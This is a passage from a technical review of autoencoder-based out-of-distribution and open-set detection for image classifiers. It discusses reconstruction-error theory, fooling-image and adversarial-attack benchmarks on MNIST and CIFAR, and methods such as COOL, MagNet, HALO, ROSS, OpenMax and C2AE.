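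*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern across a wider range of pictures, for an ordinary autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder tended to reconstruct simple pictures, such as house numbers, with smaller errors than CIFAR-10 pictures. Errors were about the same for pictures of similar complexity to CIFAR-10, and clearly larger only for more complex ones.

Their repair measures a picture's complexity by its size after lossless compression. If a picture is simpler or more complex than nearly all the training pictures, its full reconstruction error counts towards its score. Otherwise only half does. This reduced the average share of unfamiliar pictures that their detector accepted at the 95% setting from 37.6% to 33.3% across nine collections. The repair can't help with a new object in a picture of ordinary complexity, because it treats such a picture the same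 way as a valid one.

### Between two sheets

An unfamiliar input can also be easier to reconstruct because it lies between groups of familiar examples. Javid and colleagues prove this for familiar data on two parallel flat sheets and unfamiliar data on the plane halfway between them. The data vary in the same way within all three, so familiar and unfamiliar data differ only in their position along the direction perpendicular to the sheets.

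When the noise is large compared with the distance between the sheets, a noisy input could have come from either one. The denoiser averages the two possibilities and returns a point near the midplane, so it reconstructs valid inputs poorly but unfamiliar inputs near the midplane almost correctly. With less noise, noisy copies of a valid input stay close enough to its sheet for the denoiser to return them there. Noisy copies of a midplane input are moved to whichever sheet is closer, which gives a large error.

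Let $m$ be the distance from each sheet to the midplane. The table shows the average squared error across the sheets as a share of $m^2$, calculated from the formulas in their proof.

| Distance between the sheets, in noise standard deviations | Valid inputs | Midplane inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The order changes at a distance of about 2.1 noise standard deviations. Reducing the noise therefore helps this detector if the unfamiliar inputs lie between groups. It would not help Spigler's detector, which adds no noise at test time, because an ideal denoiser does not move a point exactly on the midplane at any noise level.

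The theorem also covers the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean input. This uncertainty is greatest near the midplane, where the clean input could lie on either sheet, and its total variance is on average higher for midplane inputs than for valid ones at every noise level. Spigler's curvature measure $\gamma$ depends on this total variance, so it contains the same information. However, he compares $\gamma$ with 0, and in many dimensions it can stay below 0 even in a gap. In this model, comparing $\gamma$ with its usual value for valid inputs would preserve this difference. On real images, the usual value probably varies enough between valid inputs to hide much of the difference. Javid and colleagues instead measure the sensitivity of features inside a diffusion model.

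### Inputs closer to the centre than any sample

The typical set is the region that contains nearly all of a distribution's samples, and in many dimensions it need not include the densest point. In the earlier Gaussian example of 784 independent pixels, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ideal residual is 0 at the mean and about 2.24 at a typical sample.

The length of the residual has a standard deviation of only about 0.06 across samples, so nearly all lengths fall between 2.07 and 2.41. The density is about $10^{170}$ times higher at the mean than at a typical sample, but the region around the mean has so little volume that the chance of a sample falling within half the typical distance of the mean is below 1 in $10^{108}$.

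The table gives the residuals of four inputs.

| Input | Distance from the mean | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| The mean image | 0 | 0 |
| A typical sample moved halfway to the mean | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| A typical sample | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| The mean image with eight pixels changed by 1 | 2.83 | 2.26 |

A threshold of about 2.33 would accept 95% of valid samples, but also all four of these inputs. Worse, moving any image towards the mean makes it look more familiar. Low contrast or heavy blurring would probably have a similar effect on real photographs, although the numbers would differ because their pixels are far from independent.

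Rejecting unusually short residuals as well as unusually long ones would catch some of these inputs. An accepted range of 2.07 to 2.41 would exclude the mean image and the image halfway to it, but would still accept the last image in the table, in which eight pixels are each ten standard deviations from their mean. The length of the residual measures the total deviation but not how it is spread over the pixels. SCOPED tests for atypical inputs using the ratio between the slope and the curvature of the log-density.

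### From pixels to features

Like Zhou's method, three later detectors use a pretrained network's features, an idea Spigler also suggested. None of the three trains its autoencoder with added noise, so the residual formula does not apply to them, but they still show whether using features makes unfamiliar inputs harder to reconstruct.

Jiang and colleagues still reconstruct the image itself, but they pass both the image and its reconstruction through a classifier and measure the difference between the resulting features. A change to a few pixels affects this difference only if it changes the features. Their detector adds this difference to the distance between the image's features and those of the nearest known class.

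On nine collections of unfamiliar pictures, with a fixed classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the complete detector accepted an average of 28.5% of the pictures at the 95% setting, compared with 38.3% for the best of the four existing methods tested. The reconstruction score alone was weak, with an AUROC of 0.754, while the distance to the nearest class reached 0.902. Adding the two raised the AUROC only to 0.908, but it reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted from 46.3% to 37.6%. The remaining improvement came from the complexity correction and a small adjustment to the test image's pixels.

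The detector does poorly when the unfamiliar objects are similar to the familiar ones, which the average doesn't show. When the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, the detector accepted 76.5% of them, while a simple threshold on the softmax probability accepted 62.9%. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 95.0% of them, the same as accepting pictures at random.

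Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, reconstruct the features directly. They run medical images through a general-purpose vision model, leave that model unchanged, and train a small autoencoder on the features of familiar images. They argue that the usual error wastes information by treating all directions of the residual alike. Their score is instead

$$S = d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d$$

where $d$ is the residual and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals on familiar images. Suppose that familiar residuals have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A residual of 1 in the first direction is normal and scores 1. A residual of 0.5 in the second is shorter but five standard deviations out, and it scores 25. Denouden and colleagues also used a Mahalanobis distance, but they applied it to the code.

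The new score raised the average AUROC over five tests from 0.816 to 0.860 with the same kind of autoencoder. Further analysis of microscope images supported the explanation, as more than 90% of the variance in the residuals of familiar images lay in fewer than a third of the directions, and unfamiliar images stood out more in the remaining directions. The improvement over other methods is much smaller. A Mahalanobis distance on the features themselves, which needs class labels, averaged 0.853. A linear projection scored by the plain length of the residual averaged 0.850, well above the non-linear autoencoder scored in the same way.

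Weighting the residual makes better use of small residuals, but it doesn't help when the residual is zero. An unfamiliar input whose features are reconstructed exactly has $d = 0$ and still gets the lowest possible score, as it does without weighting.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score new pictures by their codes instead of their reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder keeps only the few largest numbers in its code and sets the rest to 0, which makes each number more likely to represent one recognisable visual concept. They train one on each of several layers of a fixed ImageNet classifier and then discard the decoders. For a new picture, they compare each code by angle with the average code of the predicted class, then average the results over the layers.

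On eight collections of unfamiliar pictures, this method had an average AUROC of 0.924 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. With the convolutional network ResNet-50, the averages were closer, at 0.896 and 0.893. Earlier layers helped most with unusual textures and image corruption, while the final layer was the most informative for some collections of new objects. A user can also see which concepts a rejected picture activated. To make this easier, Karmacharya and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.5 name each concept based on the 25 training pictures that activated it most.

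All three detectors are much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs that differ obviously from the training data than those that resemble it. The table gives an AUROC for each kind of input.

| Detector and familiar data | Obviously different inputs | Similar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.983 (shrunken pictures of scenes) | 0.792 (CIFAR-100) |
| Di Salvo and colleagues, tumour cells | 1.000 (cells from unrelated medical tests) | 0.834 (other cancers and species) |
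| Karmacharya and colleagues, ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.986 (MNIST digits) | 0.726 (SSB-Hard, objects resembling ImageNet classes) |

The features a detector reads may limit what it can detect. If two pictures have the same features, any detector that reads only those features gives them the same score, however it measures the residual. Di Salvo and colleagues may have met this limit with photographs of skin lesions. Their detector learned from lesions that do not arise from pigment cells and had to reject those that do. Its AUROC was 0.592, and the eight other methods, which used the same vision model, scored between 0.49 and 0.58. The vision model may not have extracted the features that distinguish the two kinds of lesion, but there were only 1,535 training images, so a shortage of data could also explain the result.

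## Fooling inputs and deliberate attack

An autoencoder may reconstruct a stray 9 well by chance, but an attacker can search for inputs that it reconstructs well. Spigler tested his confidence score against a search for fooling images and compared it with a plain classifier and with COOL, a rival method without an autoencoder.

### COOL: output units that agree only near the data

Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, proposed the competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL), which changes only the last layer of a classifier. An ordinary classifier has one output unit per class. COOL has $\omega$ units per class, and a single softmax covers all of them. In training, each unit of the correct class has a target of $1/\omega$ and every other unit has a target of 0. At test time, the score of class $k$ is the product of its units' outputs:

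$$s_k = \omega^\omega \prod_{i=1}^{\omega} p_{ki}$$

The factor $\omega^\omega$ sets the highest possible score to 1, which a class reaches only if all its units give exactly $1/\omega$.

Suppose the classifier for 0s and 6s has two units per class. A neat 6 might give 0.5 on both "6" units, for a score of $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$. An unfamiliar 9 might give 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Adding these values would give full confidence, but multiplying them gives a score of only $4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.36$. More units make the score stricter. With ten units per class, if half give 0.15 and half give 0.05, the score is 0.24.

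The method depends on the units giving different outputs for unfamiliar inputs. They start from different random weights, and because softmax fixes the sum of their outputs, one output can rise only if others fall. Kardan and Stanley argue that this competition keeps the units from becoming identical. Training makes their outputs match on the training examples but not elsewhere. The argument is informal, but they also tested it on two classes arranged as concentric circles in a plane. A conventional network assigned the empty middle to the inner circle and everything outside to the outer one, while COOL gave high scores only near the circles. Without the softmax, COOL overgeneralised too. A deeper COOL network sometimes gave high scores in part of the empty middle.

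For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues' theorem gives another reason to expect low scores far from the data. Far enough out, one output unit gets nearly all the probability. The other units of its class are then near 0, so the product also falls to 0.

To test COOL on MNIST, Kardan and Stanley trained a small generator network with full access to the classifier to produce an image that the classifier would label with more than 99% confidence. The generator fooled a conventional network in all 200 trials, after fewer than 13 updates on average. It fooled COOL in 47% of trials and needed more than 5,000 updates. COOL was about as accurate on real digits as the conventional network (99.18% against 99.14%).

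### Spigler's benchmark

Spigler used nearly the same test. For each of the ten classes, he made 20 attempts with a single-layer generator, each with up to 10,000 updates, for a total of 200 trials per model. A trial succeeded if the model accepted the image as the intended class at the chosen threshold. He used thresholds of 90% and 99% and added Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

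He also reported thresholded accuracy, the share of valid test images that a model both labels correctly and accepts. A fooling rate means little without this figure, because a model that never gave a confidence above 89% would have a fooling rate of 0% at the 90% threshold but would reject every real digit.

The table gives both measures. The autoencoder model is the version with tied weights.

| Data and model | Accuracy, no threshold | Accuracy at 90% | Accuracy at 99% | Fooling rate at 90% | Fooling rate at 99% |
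|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network | 99.35% | 99.23% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST, COOL | 99.33% | 98.1% | 93.54% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| MNIST, autoencoder model | 98.98% | 98.11% | 96.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain network | 91.65% | 90.91% | 89.27% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, COOL | 91.23% | 87% | 65.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder model | 91.59% | 77.8% | 64.87% | 0% | 0% |

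On MNIST, the autoencoder model did best. At the 90% threshold, it accepted as many correctly labelled digits as COOL, and the generator never fooled it. At 99%, it accepted more of the digits than COOL did. COOL rejects many valid digits at that threshold because, with ten units per class, a score of 0.99 requires the correct class to receive at least 99.9% of the total probability, shared almost equally between its units.

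The Fashion-MNIST results favour COOL. Neither method accepted a fooling image, but at the 90% threshold COOL kept 87% of the valid pictures and the autoencoder model only 77.8%. At 99%, the threshold rejected about a quarter of all the test pictures with either method. Spigler trained all three Fashion-MNIST models with a strong penalty on large weights, which he did not use for the main MNIST results. This may be why even the plain network resisted most fooling attempts at 99%.

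Spigler tuned the autoencoder model more than COOL. He changed $\alpha$, the constant that sets how quickly confidence falls as the residual grows, depending on the threshold and the dataset. He kept COOL's original ten units per class throughout, and notes that more units might have helped.

COOL's fooling rate also depended heavily on the network and the search. Its rate of 4.5% on MNIST is far below the 47% that Kardan and Stanley found, and Spigler traced most of the difference to his use of ReLU units. When he switched all three models to sigmoid units, the generator fooled COOL in 95.5% of trials at the 99% threshold and the plain network in 91%. The generator still never fooled the autoencoder model, which had almost the same thresholded accuracy as COOL. When he returned to ReLU units and used a faster search, COOL's rate at the 90% threshold rose from 34.5% to 56.5%, while the autoencoder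 model's stayed at 0%. These reruns make the autoencoder model's advantage on MNIST more convincing.

### An attacker who ignores the detector

In the main trials, the generator's objective was to raise the classifier's output before the confidence score scaled it, not to lower the reconstruction error. Spigler acknowledges that this favours systems whose confidence score does not depend directly on the classifier's output. COOL's score is the product of the outputs under attack, so the attack also targeted COOL's defence.

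The autoencoder model's success in these trials is therefore not very surprising. Because its classifier and decoder share a code, an image that fools the classifier also tends to be reconstructed as a digit. If the fooling image consists of uniformly random pixel values, its distance from an all-black image is about $28/\sqrt{3} \approx 16$. A reconstructed digit is mostly black, so the residual is also about 16. This gives a confidence score of about 0.66 at the 90% setting and 0.94 at the 99% setting, both below their thresholds, so the model would reject the image regardless of the classifier's output.

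Spigler also had the generator target the final scores directly, on MNIST at the 99% threshold. This is closer to an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and tries to defeat both it and the classifier. The table shows the fooling rates for both targets.

| Target of the generator | COOL | Autoencoder model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier output | 4.5% | 0% |
| Final score | 0% | 1% |

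When the generator targeted the confidence scores directly, COOL had a lower fooling rate than Spigler's system. The gap was only two trials in 200, so it doesn't show that COOL is better, but it also doesn't support the claim in Spigler's discussion that his system significantly outperforms the other models even in this test.

Oddly, COOL did better when the generator targeted its actual score. That score, a product of ten outputs, is close to 0 for most images, which may have given the search too little guidance. An attacker with full access could use either target, and would succeed against COOL in at least 4.5% of trials and against the autoencoder model in at least 1%. By this measure, the autoencoder model still has a small advantage. But its two failures took an average of 5,471 updates, more than half the number allowed, so a longer search might well have found more.

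Spigler also tested a variant of the autoencoder model with a strong penalty on large weights. The generator produced an image that the variant accepted in every trial, after about 6,500 updates on average, but the images closely resembled real digits, so Spigler did not count them as fooling. He concludes that the variant had learned a tight boundary around the training data. The images support this, since the generator had difficulty finding an accepted image that didn't look like a digit. However, the variant's thresholded accuracy was 87.84%, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary version. The result also depends on a visual judgment of whether the images look like digits, and Spigler does not report asking independent viewers.

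For security, the benchmark shows that the model resists one weak generator on images of 784 pixels. Kardan and Stanley reasonably suggest that real attackers would often have less access than their generator did. But attackers can also search longer and better, and a longer search made a large difference when Gupta and colleagues tried to fool AlexNet with static. Spigler's tests also do not rule out that an attacker could find unfamiliar images that the autoencoder reconstructs well, as Bouman and Heskes did with much smaller networks trained without noise.

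### Small changes to valid pictures

An attacker can also start from a valid picture and change it slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Reconstruction error is a less promising defence here, because the picture starts out close to the training data.

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, can move an MNIST-sized image by a Euclidean distance of at most $28 \times 8/255 \approx 0.88$. If the autoencoder removed the whole change, the residual would grow by at most that much. Spigler's thresholds allow residuals of up to 4.13 and 2.63 when the classifier is certain, so the altered image could easily pass. Larger changes would be easier to catch.

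*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) nevertheless bases a defence on autoencoders trained only on normal examples. It rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error. Because this test is less effective when the error is small, MagNet also compares the classifier's outputs for the input and its reconstruction, and rejects the input if they differ too much. For accepted inputs, the classifier labels a reconstruction instead of the original, because the autoencoder may have removed any small alteration. MagNet can also choose at random from several autoencoders, which makes it harder for an attacker to know which one to defeat.

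According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Meng and Chen showed that MagNet withstood several attacks known at the time. It later failed when other researchers tested it with attacks adapted to the defence. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) also reports that MagNet is weak against changes whose absolute sizes add up to a small total over all pixels.

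*ARAE* (2020) proposes training the autoencoder on attacked inputs. The paper argues that an ordinary autoencoder can rely on low-level features that are enough to reconstruct almost any image, and that an attacker can exploit this with small changes to the input. In one example, a denoising autoencoder trained only on 8s reconstructed a 1 perfectly, while the autoencoder trained on attacked inputs did not. The *ARAE* autoencoder was also a much better detector under attack than another leading method.

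### Attacks on OOD detectors

An attacker can fool an OOD detector by disguising an unfamiliar input as familiar or by making a familiar one look unfamiliar. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when fog covers the road. If an attacker disguises the fog as a familiar scene, the car does not slow down. Making a familiar scene look unfamiliar would cause a false alarm.

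Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject an altered but valid picture. MagNet is supposed to reject it. *HALO* counts that rejection as an error, and *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also objects to detectors that raise such needless alarms. Results from tests that count rejection as correct are therefore not directly comparable with results from tests that count it as an error. A system that passes rejected inputs to a person may tolerate these alarms, but one that must run unattended may not.

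Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked several detectors trained on CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The table gives the AUROC averaged over their six sets of unfamiliar pictures.

| Training method | No attack | Familiar inputs attacked | Unfamiliar inputs attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training plus examples of unfamiliar pictures | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
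| ATOM, which also trains on attacked unfamiliar pictures | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| HALO, which trains against attacks on both kinds | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

The detector in the first row is nearly perfect without an attack, but under attack it ranks almost every pair of inputs in the wrong order. ATOM, an earlier defence, protects somewhat against disguised unfamiliar inputs but hardly at all against attacks on familiar ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found the same thing in a small two-dimensional example, where training against one kind of attack left the network vulnerable to the other.

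HALO's resistance to attack comes with some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attackers who knew less about the network found HALO somewhat harder to defeat, which makes it less likely that the main attack failed only for technical reasons. But the protection does not extend well to harder data. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were attacked, none of the methods tested had an AUROC above 0.5. HALO also requires retraining the classifier.

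Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid retraining by adding noise at test time. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an input and applies an existing detector to each. It takes the median $m$ of the 25 scores, where a high score means familiar, and measures their spread $d$ as the median distance from $m$. The final score is

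$$S = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m \le t \\ t + (m - t)\left(1 + \dfrac{\lambda}{d}\right) & \text{if } m > t \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the value that 95% of valid inputs exceed, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for stable scores. The idea is that noise changes the score of a familiar input less than that of an unfamiliar one. Inputs with a low median get no bonus, because some very unfamiliar inputs have stable but low scores.

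The amount of noise determines how much ordinary performance the method gives up for resistance to attack. The table shows the average AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and input changes of up to 8/255.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Familiar inputs attacked | Unfamiliar inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
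| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1. At this setting, the best version of ROSS had an AUROC of 0.588 against disguised unfamiliar inputs, compared with 0.196 for the best of the seven existing detectors they tested. The improvement is large, but 0.588 is only slightly above chance, and this version still accepted 82% of the unfamiliar pictures at the 95% setting. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS had an AUROC below 0.5 under the same attack.

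Even these figures may be too favourable, because the main attack targeted the existing detector inside ROSS rather than the final score, much as Spigler's main trials targeted only the classifier. Stoica and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, using five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255. It was weaker than the main attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher. They argue that the underlying detector gives an attacker more precise information than the noisy final score does. That is plausible, but a stronger adaptive attack might exist. An attacker who knows the whole defence can also still use the main attack, and so can do at least as well as these figures show.

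In a test of finding defects in photographs of manufactured goods, attackers who knew the defence lowered the detector's performance clearly further than a standard attack did. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.977 without an attack, 0.762 under a standard attack and 0.671 when the attacker accounted for every component of the defence. On a second collection of products, the two attacks gave almost the same AUROC, 0.618 for the standard attack and 0.625 for the informed one.

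### Attacks on reconstruction error

None of these recent tests involved an attack on a denoising autoencoder. The closest recent evidence comes from tools that detect AI-generated images by their reconstruction error. A generative model tends to reconstruct generated images better than real photographs, so these tools treat a small error as a sign that an image is fake.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) showed in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can raise this error with changes people do not notice. The three detectors they tested then accepted many fake images as real. Images made to defeat one detector also tended to defeat the others, so the attacker may not need to know which one is in use.

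Raising the reconstruction error would cause false alarms in an OOD detector like Spigler's. To get an unfamiliar input accepted, an attacker would have to lower the error. Demchenko and colleagues' result therefore shows that attackers can manipulate reconstruction error, but not how easily they could make a meaningless image pass as a digit.

Results differ in other work on how fragile such detectors are. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) reports that the reconstruction error of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps, somewhat resists direct attack, and suggests that the repeated steps weaken the attacker's changes. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) finds detectors based on diffusion models highly vulnerable to an attacker who knows both the detector and the diffusion model. The successful attacks are the stronger evidence, since a failed attack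 may simply have been too weak.

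## Open-set and one-class recognition

In open-set recognition, the unfamiliar inputs are ordinary examples of classes absent from training, like the 9 given to a classifier trained on 0s and 6s, whereas fooling images are found by deliberate search.

The difficulty of such a task depends partly on how many of the classes are unknown. Spigler measures this with a number called openness:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{known classes}}{\text{all classes}}}$$

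On MNIST, the openness is 0 when all ten digits are known, 0.29 when five are known and 0.68 when only one is. *C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) uses an older formula, which for $K$ known classes out of $N$ amounts to $1 - \sqrt{2K/(N+K)}$. With six known digits, it gives 0.13 and Spigler's gives 0.23, so openness figures from different papers may not be comparable.

### Spigler's test on digits

Spigler drew ten random sets of known digits for each set size from one to nine. He trained the plain network, COOL and the autoencoder model on each set, then tested them on all ten digits. Only one set contains all ten digits, so he ran that test once. A model had to give the correct label with a confidence above 99%.

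He scored the models by their F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In open-set tests, precision is usually the share of accepted inputs that the system labels correctly, and recall is the share of valid inputs that it accepts and labels correctly. Suppose a test contains 1,000 images of each digit, and a system accepts and correctly labels 95% of the valid digits but also accepts 10% of the unknown ones.

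| Known digits | Correctly labelled | Unknown but accepted | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 4,750 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| One | 950 | 900 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The system distinguishes known digits from unknown ones equally well in both rows. Its F-measure falls because the second test contains nine unknown digits for every known one. A falling F-measure curve therefore doesn't prove that a detector gets worse as openness increases.

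Spigler plots the F-measure against openness but gives no table, so readers can only judge the differences by eye. He concludes that the autoencoder model performed better than the other two. Part of its advantage over COOL probably comes from the threshold, since COOL already kept fewer valid digits than the autoencoder model at the 99% setting in the fooling benchmark, where no digit was unknown.

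The test also gave the models a second way to reject an input. Every network had outputs for all ten digits, even if its training set contained only five, and the training target for the other five outputs was always 0. If a network assigned an input to one of these untrained classes, Spigler counted that as a rejection, whatever the confidence. This was probably rare, since the training discouraged it, but he does not report how many rejections arose this way. A classifier with outputs only for its known classes could not reject inputs this way. The rule applied to all three models, so it does not obviously favour the autoencoder, but it makes the F-measures harder to compare with those from other papers.

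### A single known digit

In the one-class test, Spigler trained a separate model on each MNIST digit and tested how well it rejected the other nine. He compared the autoencoder model with COOL and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that draws a boundary around the training examples. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over the ten digits, was 0.964 for the autoencoder model, 0.952 for the SVM and 0.753 for COOL.

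COOL's low figure isn't surprising, because with one known class every training example has the same target output, and a network can minimize the training loss by giving that output for every image. Nothing forces its output units to differ from one another when the image shows a different digit. The autoencoder still has to reproduce each image, so it must learn something about the digit's shape.

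The autoencoder and the SVM differ by only 0.012 in AUROC, and the comparison may favour the autoencoder. For this task, Spigler raised the autoencoder's training noise from 0.2 to 0.3 and added a strong penalty on large weights. He used a single SVM setting for all ten digits and does not explain how he chose either model's values. The SVM's result could depend heavily on the constant $\gamma$ in its similarity measure, $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$. With Spigler's value of 0.1, similarity falls from 0.08 for images 5 units apart to 0.00005 for images 10 units apart. Another value could well eliminate the difference between the two models.

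An average over ten digits also hides how much the results differ between digits, as they did between 1s and 8s in the similar tests by Denouden and colleagues.

### OpenMax and the pattern of the logits

Spigler did not compare his model with OpenMax, the replacement for softmax that Bendale and Boult had proposed in 2015. OpenMax needs no autoencoder and works with a classifier that someone has already trained. It uses the whole list of logits, which Bendale and Boult call the activation vector, and checks whether that list looks normal for the predicted class:

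1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (20 per class in their main tests). This distribution is a common model for extreme values.
3. For a new input, use the fitted distributions to estimate how unusual its distance from each of the top-ranked classes is.
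4. Reduce the logit of each such class according to that estimate, and add the amounts removed to a new logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The car-and-truck classifier from the earlier example gives a dog logits of 5 for "truck" and 1 for "car", so it calls the dog a truck with 98% confidence. If OpenMax finds that the dog's activation vector is far from the average truck's, it might remove 90% of the "truck" logit and leave the "car" logit unchanged. The logits would then be 0.5 for "truck", 1 for "car" and 4.5 for "unknown", which gives "unknown" a probability of 95%.

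Bendale and Boult expected this to work particularly well on fooling images. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish. A search for a fooling image raises the "hammerhead" logit or lowers the others without preserving that pattern, so the activation vector is far from the class average. Photographs of unknown objects are harder to detect. Many also lie far from the average, but an unknown species of shark may produce nearly the same pattern as a known one, only weaker. The probability threshold in step 5 is meant to catch some of these.

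Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a pretrained AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from 360 classes absent from training, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or about 4% of the total. The improvement was largest for the fooling images, but Nguyen and colleagues had made those to deceive ordinary networks, not OpenMax. Bendale and Boult argue plausibly that to fool OpenMax, an attacker would also have to keep the other 999 logits in proportion, but they did not test such an attack.

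OpenMax improves little on softmax on small datasets with unknown objects and no fooling images. Oza and Patel list AUROCs of 0.695 for OpenMax and 0.677 for softmax on CIFAR-10 with six known classes. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20 of its 200 classes known, they list 0.576 for OpenMax and 0.577 for softmax.

### Adding reconstruction to the classifier

These results may be weak because the logits contain too little information about the input. A classifier need not keep details that don't help it separate the known classes, but those details may distinguish an unknown object from the known ones. Three later methods use reconstruction to keep or recover such information. None of them trains on inputs with Gaussian noise, so the residual formula does not apply to them.

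*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi et al., 2018) introduces a method called CROSR. It takes a short code from each of several stages of the classifier and trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from these codes. At test time CROSR discards the decoder, so it does not use the reconstruction error. It combines the codes with the logits, measures the distance from the combined vector to each class average, and then proceeds as OpenMax does.

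This design can separate two possible effects. Reconstruction might help by changing what the classifier learns, or the codes might help by giving the detector more information. The table shows F-measures averaged over the ten known classes and "unknown".

| Known data and network | Unknown data | Ordinary training, OpenMax | Training with reconstruction, OpenMax | Full CROSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
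| MNIST, plain network | Letters from many alphabets | 0.680 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| MNIST, plain network | Random noise | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-10, plain network | Cropped ImageNet pictures | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Cropped ImageNet pictures | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

On the letters, most of the improvement came from training with reconstruction, even when the detector did not use the codes. With the plain network on CIFAR-10, all of the improvement came from the codes. Yoshihashi and colleagues say the reconstruction loss alone brought no gain on natural images, but in their own results for DenseNet, a stronger classifier, it improved the F-measure on all four collections of unknown pictures, and the codes added at most 0.004. Random noise, the easiest case for the ordinary network, became harder to reject. The codes also have to be short. Without compression,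 using them lowered the F-measure on the cropped pictures to 0.621, below that of ordinary OpenMax.

Oza and Patel's method, C2AE, uses the reconstruction error and makes it depend on the class. They train a classifier, freeze its encoder, and then train a decoder that receives the image's code and a class label. The label scales and shifts the numbers in the code. If the label is correct, the decoder has to reproduce the image. If it is wrong, the target is a training image of a different class, so the decoder learns to reconstruct the input badly.

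At test time, the decoder reconstructs the input once with each known label, and the system keeps the smallest error. If the known labels are "0" and "6", an image of a 6 should give a small error with "6", while an image of a 9 should give large errors with both. The system returns the classifier's label if the smallest error is below a threshold and rejects the input otherwise. Running the decoder once per known class would be slow with 1,000 classes.

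The wrong labels also help to set the threshold. Even without examples of unknown classes, they show what the errors look like when no label fits. On photographs of house numbers, the errors for wrong labels during training were distributed much like the errors for unknown digits at test time.

Oza and Patel tested the parts of C2AE on photographs of faces, with 12 known people and up to 5,705 unknown ones. Thresholding the softmax probability worked worst. An ordinary decoder did better, but its F-measure fell quickly as openness increased. After training with wrong labels, the F-measure stayed fairly stable. They present this as evidence for the wrong-label training, but they changed the threshold at the same time. The ordinary decoder's threshold was 95% of the largest error on any training image, so a single badly reconstructed face could set it far too high. The full method also used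 the openness of each test to estimate how common unknown faces would be, something a user would rarely know. Assuming instead that half of all inputs were unknown made the results only slightly worse.

### One autoencoder for each class

A single autoencoder that covers all the known classes may also reconstruct inputs in the gaps between them, as Bouman and Heskes found with an image that mixed a 0 and a 1. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, therefore give each class its own small autoencoder. Their method, CSSR, reconstructs features from the last stage of a classifier rather than pixels, and the errors replace the logits:

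$$p_k = \frac{e^{-\gamma d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma d_j}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the features and their reconstruction by the autoencoder for class $k$, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The classifier and the autoencoders are trained together, so the features also adapt to give the autoencoder for the correct class a smaller error than the others.

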